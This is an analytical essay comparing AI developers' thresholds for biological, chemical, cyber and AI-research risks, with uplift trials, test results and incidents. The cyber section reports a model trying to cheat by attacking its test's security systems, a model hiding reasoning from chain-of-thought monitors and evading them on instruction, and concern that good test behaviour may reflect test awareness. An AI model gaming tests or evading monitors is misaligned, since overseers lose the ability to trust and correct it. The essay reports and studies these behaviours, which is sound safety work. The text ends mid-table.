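Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for each threat model, and the company's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry are divided similarly. Google has a single critical level for CBRN. This section gives the September 2025 wording of that level.

| Threshold | User | Weapon | What the model must add | Baseline |
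|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Significant help | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New chemical or biological weapons | A working substitute for a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful help that enables them to succeed | The tools of 2021 |
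| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no person at all | Highly dangerous new threats; for a model working alone, also some known ones | Enough help for the expert to succeed, or the whole job | Not stated |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon in Google's reference scenarios | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

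Anthropic defines CB-2 much more precisely than CB-1. CB-2 concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. For CB-1, the policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background but doesn't define how much help is "significant".

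OpenAI's Critical level assumes the user is an expert, who may already have the knowledge that Anthropic's threshold requires the model to supply. A model that gave this expert one missing piece of knowledge could reach OpenAI's level without being able to replace anyone. Google's wording is broader than both. It refers to expected harm, which accounts for how many people might try to cause it, but outsiders can't apply this threshold without the reference scenarios.

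Well-funded groups that want known weapons fall outside both of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic assumes that AI would make little difference to these groups because they could already make such weapons. Thezvi mostly rejects this reasoning because making a task much easier matters even if some people can already do it. A group may never start a project that would take five years, but might start if it would take only one year.

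### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has changed its threshold for sophisticated actors more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By early 2026 the threshold concerned new weapons and, The Next Web reports, covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. On May 26 Anthropic changed it again, so that a model now crosses the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, allowing a team to go from design to use without recruiting a leading specialist. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat model of concern more closely.

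The change soon affected a result. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Under the old wording, it would have been hard to argue that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. Four months earlier, Anthropic had judged that its best model could not yet give such actors any uplift in making new weapons.

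There is a good case for the new wording. Almost any capable research assistant helps an expert significantly, if only by reading the literature faster, so the old threshold would soon have covered every frontier model. If rare experts are the bottleneck, a developer should test whether a model can replace them. Testers can also compare a team that has the model with one that has such an expert, which is easier than deciding whether some amount of help is "significant".

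Thezvi accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A model could make a weapon more likely without replacing anyone. Suppose a team has funding for four years but its project needs eight. A model that doubles the pace of ordinary work could let the same people finish before the money runs out. Or suppose ten teams each have a 2% chance of success, and a model raises this to 4% by catching routine mistakes. The expected number of successes doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

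Thezvi also thinks that a team may be held up by only one or two gaps in its knowledge, which a single conversation could fill. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its models have poor strategic judgment. But a team with good judgment may need only a fact or a technique from the model.

The new wording affected the finding more than it affected Anthropic's filters. Although Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, it restricted the model's help with *dual-use* biology, meaning research that could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic has a similar plan for a model above the threshold, which is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use.

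For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights against well-resourced attackers, at roughly RAND's fourth security level. Filters on a company's service don't restrain someone who has stolen the weights. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's security is still at the ASL-3 standard, which doesn't aim to stop nation states. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would therefore have drawn attention to the gap between Anthropic's security and its recommendation.

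### How likely a new weapon is

Anthropic's August Risk Report breaks the danger from new weapons into three steps, and thezvi gives an estimate for each. Each relevant actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon. An attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If it does, the weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident.

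Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. The overall range thezvi reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with there being ten such actors.

Even the low end isn't negligible given the potential damage. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and expects that a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. A chance of one in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, so at ten times the damage the expected loss would be twice Anthropic's COVID-19 figure. A chance of one in 20,000 per decade is 400 times smaller, which gives an expected loss of around a billion dollars a year.

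Thezvi thinks the estimates are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release, and asks how many attempts each actor could make. He also says Anthropic believes somebody is probably already attempting such weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. If they do, the danger depends mostly on the second and third steps, and AI could directly affect the second.

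### Two trials with novices

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet group's plans an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group's 63%. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out dangerous help to novices, and it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

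The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in early 2026. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless hands-on tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

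This is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The two percentages represent only four successes among 77 people in the AI group and five among 76 in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI having hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

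Anthropic cites an uplift figure of 1.42 from a study of 2025 models. Thezvi says that uplift of this size doesn't worry him much. He is more concerned about a tenfold acceleration, or about AI enabling people to do things they could not otherwise do at all. A small average could hide such new abilities if a few participants gained a great deal and most gained nothing.

### Why written and laboratory results can disagree

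Models have outscored specialists on written tests for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, contains virology questions, some with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that expert virologists average 22.1% on this test and that the model scored 58%. The model also scored 81% and 87% on two longer exercises about known pathogens, passing Anthropic's mark of 80% on both.

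The usual explanation for the difference is hands-on skill. Written instructions may say to wait until cells look healthy, but somebody who has never grown cells doesn't know what healthy ones look like. People learn such things by practice, and a model that can describe every step may not be able to teach them. If lack of hands-on skill is the main thing that stops novices, a model can greatly improve their plans while hardly changing how many succeed.

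The evidence from Mythos 5.1 suggests a further reason, which is that a novice would get less from the model than an expert would, even on paper. Expert testers found that the model made order-of-magnitude errors, presented guesses as figures, and produced plans that were too optimistic. It readily revised these plans when challenged, but Anthropic observed that users who didn't know how to challenge it tended to carry the errors forward. Better models might remove this obstacle without any change in people's laboratory skills.

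The two kinds of study also differ in how much a single mistake matters. A written plan with one fatal flaw can still earn a high mark, whereas one failed step can ruin weeks of laboratory work. Active Site's participants had a laboratory, which an attacker might lack, but a determined attacker could spend longer on the task than they did. The trial also used models from the middle of 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how much Mythos 5.1 could help the same people. A trial that gave one group of novices both a written exercise and laboratory work, using a current model, would show more directly whether better plans lead to more successes.

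Until someone runs such a trial, Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed CB-1, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model has. Written tests are now of little use for comparing these models. Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the virology test, 59% to 55%, but Opus 5 scored higher on an older version, 59% to 56%. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can get round the checks that suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA, because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work.

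Weak results among novices are little evidence that a model would not help a well-resourced team, because such a team already has people who can do the laboratory work and catch many of the model's mistakes.

### Can a model replace a specialist?

Anthropic's September system card describes a more relevant exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

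Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The experts kept a small advantage because they spotted technical details that the model had missed. This result comes close to what CB-2 describes, but only five teams took part, and they produced plans without having to carry them out. The plant experts were also not necessarily world-leading, so the model may be able to replace an ordinary specialist but not a rare one.

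Other evidence suggested that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In a separate exercise, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was below CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas and was poor at evaluating its own plans.

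*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the threshold but objects that too much depends on a few people's judgment. The expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten specialists, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. One person's view can change the result of a panel that small, as the chemist who gave a 0 shows.

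According to the review, elicitation may also have been weak in an automated test of biological design, where the people in the comparison group had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. Its most serious objection is that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, though it had given outside testers access for other risks. An outside assessment seems feasible, since SecureBio had already done one for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, with access to unpublished evidence.

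The latest results cover Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's account of two more team exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

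Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times as fast. The estimate is rough, and most of the plans would probably have failed in practice, but the new wording of CB-2 leaves out this kind of help, even when it saves a lot of time. If feasibility improves while models remain poor at original ideas, a model could make a dangerous project much easier without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

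Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the CB-2 threshold, but he wants to know what score would have put it above. He also doubts that the method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic could answer his question about the score by publishing a cutoff for feasibility, as it does for its automated tests of known weapons.

### Telling misuse from research

Thresholds are defined by type of user, but a filter can only check what the user types. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible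 and better at evading the immune system.

A research grant applicant probably has scientific training and access to a laboratory, so this case doesn't involve a typical novice attacker. The applicant may also have had an ordinary scientific purpose, since scientists do give pathogens new properties to study how diseases might change, although such research is controversial. Anthropic blocked the request because of what the work could lead to, and didn't have to prove what the applicant intended.

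The cases provide little evidence about how much AI helps an attacker, because they include only attempts that Anthropic noticed and chose for being notable. Only one of the attempts at misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone was copying a model's abilities. The lack of known weapons misuse on the strongest models is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

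Such a broad filter makes Fable less useful to legitimate users. When the filter blocks a question, the system passes it to the less capable Opus 5, and at first this happened even with many ordinary health questions. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which reduced these cases by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable for much of their work. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities, so passing a question to it reduces the danger only if Opus 5's own safeguards work.

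Researchers who need more can apply for verified access. Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations doing beneficial biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Verification should keep out most novices, who have no credentials to show. It may be less effective against the users in the second threat model, because a well-funded team with trained scientists can look much like a legitimate laboratory.

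### The filter gap

The Next Web reports that during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with its models through the platforms on which Anthropic collects human feedback. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters on this traffic and the records staff would have needed to review it. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors couldn't have screened out even the novices in the first threat model.

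After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose purpose could have been harmless or harmful, but no clearly concerning misuse.

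This makes a serious incident unlikely, but the search could have missed an attacker employed by one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got such a job, with red-teaming as a suitable role. The attacker's transcripts would have been among the 378, and staff read only a sample of those. If ten of the 378 had come from an attacker and staff had drawn their sample of 30 from the same group, they would have had about a 43% chance of missing all ten. Reading the other 348 would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size.

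A few contractors also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, which gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access the same day.

Anthropic raised its February rating and concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought, although this one had very probably done no harm. That conclusion is right, because the argument for releasing models with CB-1 abilities depends on the filters. An analyst can estimate how often a determined user gets past a running filter, but that estimate does not cover traffic that never reaches the filter.

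The case also shows why a threat model should say how a user reaches the model. Anthropic had considered customers trying to get past its filters and thieves stealing its weights. In its February report, it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, although a novice could have reached an unfiltered model by taking a job there.

### Why radiological and nuclear weapons are often separate

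The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover only chemical and biological weapons, although developers write "CBRN" as if it were one danger. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy also cover only these two, according to its *Voluntary commitments*, but its 2025 policy still had a threshold for CBRN as a whole.

A model could help an attacker more with biological weapons than with nuclear ones, mainly because the obstacles are different. A nuclear weapon needs special material that only large industrial facilities can produce, and governments guard and monitor it closely. Even if a model explained the physics perfectly, this material would be almost as hard to get. Biological agents can reproduce and don't require comparable industry, so a lack of knowledge and skill is a larger part of what stops an attacker.

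Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, also require getting hold of the material. They could contaminate a city centre and cause great economic damage, but they would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. Thezvi considers a chemical attack, or a biological one that doesn't spread from person to person, terrible but a much smaller threat than a pandemic. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both put chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones.

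The other reason, and the one OpenAI gives, is secrecy. A company's testers may not be allowed to know which answers would be dangerous. Governments can do part of this work. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic develop a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

These reasons support testing for nuclear risks differently, but they don't justify ignoring them. The argument about materials is strongest for individuals and small groups. But if a state already has the facilities, AI might speed up its engineering or help it hide what it is doing. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would cover that kind of help. A developer that leaves nuclear weapons off its main list therefore needs to arrange for a government to test its models for nuclear weapons capabilities.

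## Whether cyber offence is a catastrophic risk

Cyberattacks are much more common than attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, so developers have a long record to study, but they draw different conclusions from it. OpenAI and Google set capability thresholds for cyber offence. Anthropic has no such threshold, but since April 2026 it has withheld its models' strongest cyber abilities from the general public.

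### Similar caution, different commitments

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes that the company's safeguards should prevent: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, the same standard of harm that Google uses for CBRN.

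Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and gives no reason for leaving it out. One likely reason is that Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have done limited damage in the past. Thezvi calls the omission "odd, even now". He understands the argument that cyber offence isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

Past attacks give that argument some support. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, was among the worst on record. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The financial break-in, one of OpenAI's own scenarios, might also fall short of that threshold.

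But the record comes from a time when every large attack needed many hours of skilled work. Anthropic's historical test allows for such changes, and its handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that it expects one in cyber offence. It restricted the model to selected defenders under Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the model's ability to find and exploit serious software flaws.

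Anthropic later released the same abilities in two forms. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but broader filters. When the filters detect cyber work, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

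The Responsible Scaling Policy required none of this. Outsiders can read the cyber test results in Anthropic's system cards, but they have no risk rating to challenge and no rule for when Anthropic must restrict its next model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes the cyber entry from Anthropic's older policy. It came out on February 13, eleven days before Anthropic replaced that policy.

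Anthropic's core threat models still cover cyber attacks that an AI model carries out itself, but not attacks that a person carries out using the model. The sabotage threat model, for example, includes a model that plants or exploits security flaws inside an organisation that relies on it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili similarly want policymakers to treat Mythos as a question of losing control of AI as well as of misuse.

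### How a cyber threat model is built

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to start with the worst plausible outcomes, using past disasters such as NotPetya and the advice of specialists. They then write out the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps an attacker must take. In outline, the attacker studies a target, gets in, gains wider access, avoids detection, and steals data or causes damage. Developers can describe these steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. For each scenario, they specify the attacker, the tools and skills required, and the likely damage. Finally, they ask which bottlenecks a model could ease.

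Whether cyber offence is a catastrophic risk depends on who is attacking. A novice mainly lacks skill, and AI could provide the knowledge. A criminal group may have the skill but too few people to handle more victims, and AI could provide the labour. A state team may have both and still spend months looking for one unknown flaw, and AI could save it time. Most companies' thresholds concentrate on low-skilled attackers. The Forum points out that they generally don't address highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's thresholds are a partial exception, because the highest level also covers a model that helps experts develop new strategies against well-protected targets.

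The target matters as well. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, of which 20 go into finding a new software flaw and 80 into everything else. A model that takes over the other 80 hours lets the same group attack five times as many targets, while a model that only finds the flaw lets it attack a quarter more. But if a target has no known weakness, the group can't get in without a new flaw, and finding one becomes the bottleneck.

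This helps to explain why companies emphasise different abilities. Anthropic's investigators think AI adds more risk by making attackers faster across the whole kill chain than by developing *exploits* (ways of taking advantage of a flaw). That is plausible for the ordinary organisations in most of their cases. OpenAI's highest threshold concerns *hardened* systems, which have strong protections and where finding new flaws matters more. In related work published in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind examined whole attack chains to find the stages where AI could most reduce an attacker's costs.

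By early 2026 the Forum saw a consensus forming around two kinds of threshold. One is crossed when a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when a model can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The Forum recommends judging both by combining several tests, and suggests testing whether a model can plan attacks, discover unknown flaws, develop complex malicious software, widen its access inside a system, and attack a hardened target alone.

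The Forum left open whether a model might help a single attacker cause a disaster or help thousands of novices cause damage that is catastrophic only in total. If 20,000 attacks each cost $10 million, the total would be $200 billion, though no single attack would look catastrophic.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's *High* level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

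A model can reach the *Critical* level in either of two ways:

- It finds *zero-days*, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers, and develops working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model it was still developing. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection of the weights.

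OpenAI also introduced monitoring for all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting, and trigger a security response when they detect high-risk activity. The company said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

OpenAI had separately paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs until it had set stricter requirements for them. It restarted its large frontier run on August 28.

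Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but its training data may have included some of those flaws. In one task, OpenAI saw Astra fail to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recall a different one and succeed with that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

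Trials on real software were more informative because they more closely matched the threshold's wording. Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, but no ideas about how to achieve the goal. It broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to try the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control within 12 hours.

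The system card also includes the following results. The security company Irregular ran the FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench tests, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" tasks only | The same | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
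| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack tasks at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra succeed against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but the threshold requires success in "many" such systems. The finding depended on what counts as hardened and how many systems count as "many". The Forum had warned in February that companies had little agreement on best security practice. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical designation could have argued that Astra was only High. OpenAI chose the reading that required more safeguards and designated Astra as Critical on September 1.

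It decided that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk and released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. There was no published list of Critical safeguards to follow, so it apparently had to decide what was sufficient as the launch approached.

Some safeguards are meant to stop malicious users. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get round safety training, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters check for dangerous content that the model fails to refuse, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter limits.

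Other safeguards protect against the model itself. OpenAI built a test based on the earlier break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the runs that simulated the original test conditions, and Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to most outside uses in which Astra can operate tools. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs at the same time as the model, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor stops it.

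The monitor has a more serious weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI treats good alignment as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer. But much of the evidence of good alignment comes from tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that these tests can show less when a model knows it is being tested. If Astra behaved well only because it recognised the tests, it might also be able to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

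### Whole attacks in a simulated network

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on longer operations with The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber completed it on their best attempts.

A model's best attempt shows what it can do, but not how reliably it can do it. If a model had a 95% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps and could not retry any, it would complete all of them in about one run in five. That might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but each failure gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

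The Forum notes that simulated networks of this kind lack active defenders. On another set of Irregular's exercises, Astra averaged a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in avoiding detection. Results from an undefended network may therefore overstate what a model could do against an organisation with a good security team, but they are a better guide to what it could do against the many organisations without one.

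### What banned users did with AI

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user did and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. If they had multiplied the points instead, a user who had built working malware but had no known victim could have scored zero. The score measures how worrying a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

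Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user employed was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. How people used the model was a better guide to risk. Most wanted help with preparation, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 people used it to move through a network after breaking in, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

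Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how attackers link the steps of an operation and let AI run them, now separates high-risk attackers from the rest better than skill does. Their main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, which received the maximum score of 100. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users did, but its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack autonomously.

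The study supports the point about skill better than the point about orchestration. Guru and colleagues measured skill across all 832 accounts but did not report a separate measure of orchestration, and their case for it depends heavily on one campaign. The score also includes the model's contribution to the harm, so a user who hands more of an attack to AI may score higher partly because of how the score is calculated.

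The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the researchers kept only those they had enough detail about. Skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection, so the skilled people in the sample may be unusually careless. If so, the study understates how much skill matters. The sample also leaves out people who used other companies' models. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

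Later cases Anthropic reported also suggest that attackers need less skill than before. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy each ran sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. None of the cyber cases involved Fable or Mythos, as Anthropic would expect if its restrictions worked.

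None of these cases comes close to a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it. They are better evidence that AI increases the total harm from many smaller attacks, which SaferAI also tries to estimate for ransomware. The main evidence about the risk of a single attack on the scale of OpenAI's three scenarios still comes from tests of what models can do.

### How defensive use changes the decision

Attackers need largely the same skills to find a flaw as defenders need to fix it. A company that restricts these abilities in its models may therefore prevent some attacks but make others easier. The Forum recommends that developers weigh the benefits to defenders when choosing safeguards. In the earlier rule for acting under uncertainty, the downside of safeguards is then greater, because it includes the attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help.

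Giving defenders access to a model before attackers can reduce the harm from its cyber capabilities. Suppose a model can find 60 serious flaws in a widely used program. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers can use any of the 60 until fixes arrive. If defenders get it three months earlier and fix 50, attackers have only 10 left. But an organisation that never installs the fixes remains exposed to all 60, which is a particular problem for old industrial equipment.

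Filters have difficulty distinguishing defenders from attackers who make the same request, so companies also check who is asking. Anthropic sends some dual-use requests through a verification programme for security professionals. OpenAI offers approved users a version of its service called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue.

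Such programmes make user vetting part of the threat model. OpenAI plans for attackers who take over a trusted account and for approved users who go beyond their permitted work. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. For people without approved access, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere more than it ultimately wants, and sometimes to block legitimate security work.

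Guru and colleagues expect capable AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can find flaws before they release new software. They also expect a difficult transition, which seems likely because much of the software already in use has undiscovered flaws, and attackers can search for them as soon as they have a strong enough model. Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix those flaws, but only until attackers can get similar abilities from a rival developer's model or one they can download.

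## How to tell when AI research has been automated

A head start for defenders lasts only until other models catch up, and AI that does AI research could shorten that time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all set thresholds for AI research automation. These are harder to apply than the thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, because the harm would come from what faster research leads to, not from the research itself, such as a model designing a better training method.

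### How faster research becomes a danger

Anthropic is concerned about rapid progress in energy, robotics and weapons development, but it tests for the automation of AI research first. It expects models to be strongest in AI research and finds their ability there easier to assess. It also thinks that faster AI research alone could make the other threats from AI develop very quickly.

AI could also advance faster than safeguards. Suppose a dangerous ability is 18 months away at the present pace and the safeguards against it take 12 months to build, which leaves the developer six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed but work on safeguards does not, the ability arrives after nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. Oversight would have the same problem. At the pace in OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, a new generation of models could arrive every four weeks.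 If a developer published a risk report every three to six months, each report would have to cover three to six generations.

The third concern is concentration of power. Google warns that anyone with enough computing power and a model that fully automates AI research could soon reach capabilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. A company or state could pull ahead too quickly for its rivals to catch up, even if the model did exactly what its users wanted.

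Safety research might speed up too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published in August 2026, Claude searched for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude closed 85% of the measured safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

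This is good evidence that AI can help with safeguards, but Claude had benchmarks to improve against, and no one has a benchmark for a danger they have not foreseen. Faster AI research also would not make a legislature or a power company work faster.

### What each company counts as automation

The thresholds differ in how much of the work AI must do and how much faster progress must become.

| Threshold | What the AI must do | Pace or cost | Main response |
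|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Compared with the same researchers in 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a "superhuman" research scientist, or cause a generation's worth of improvement in a model | For the second test, one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
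| Google, acceleration | Have helped to speed up AI development | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | RAND's third security level |
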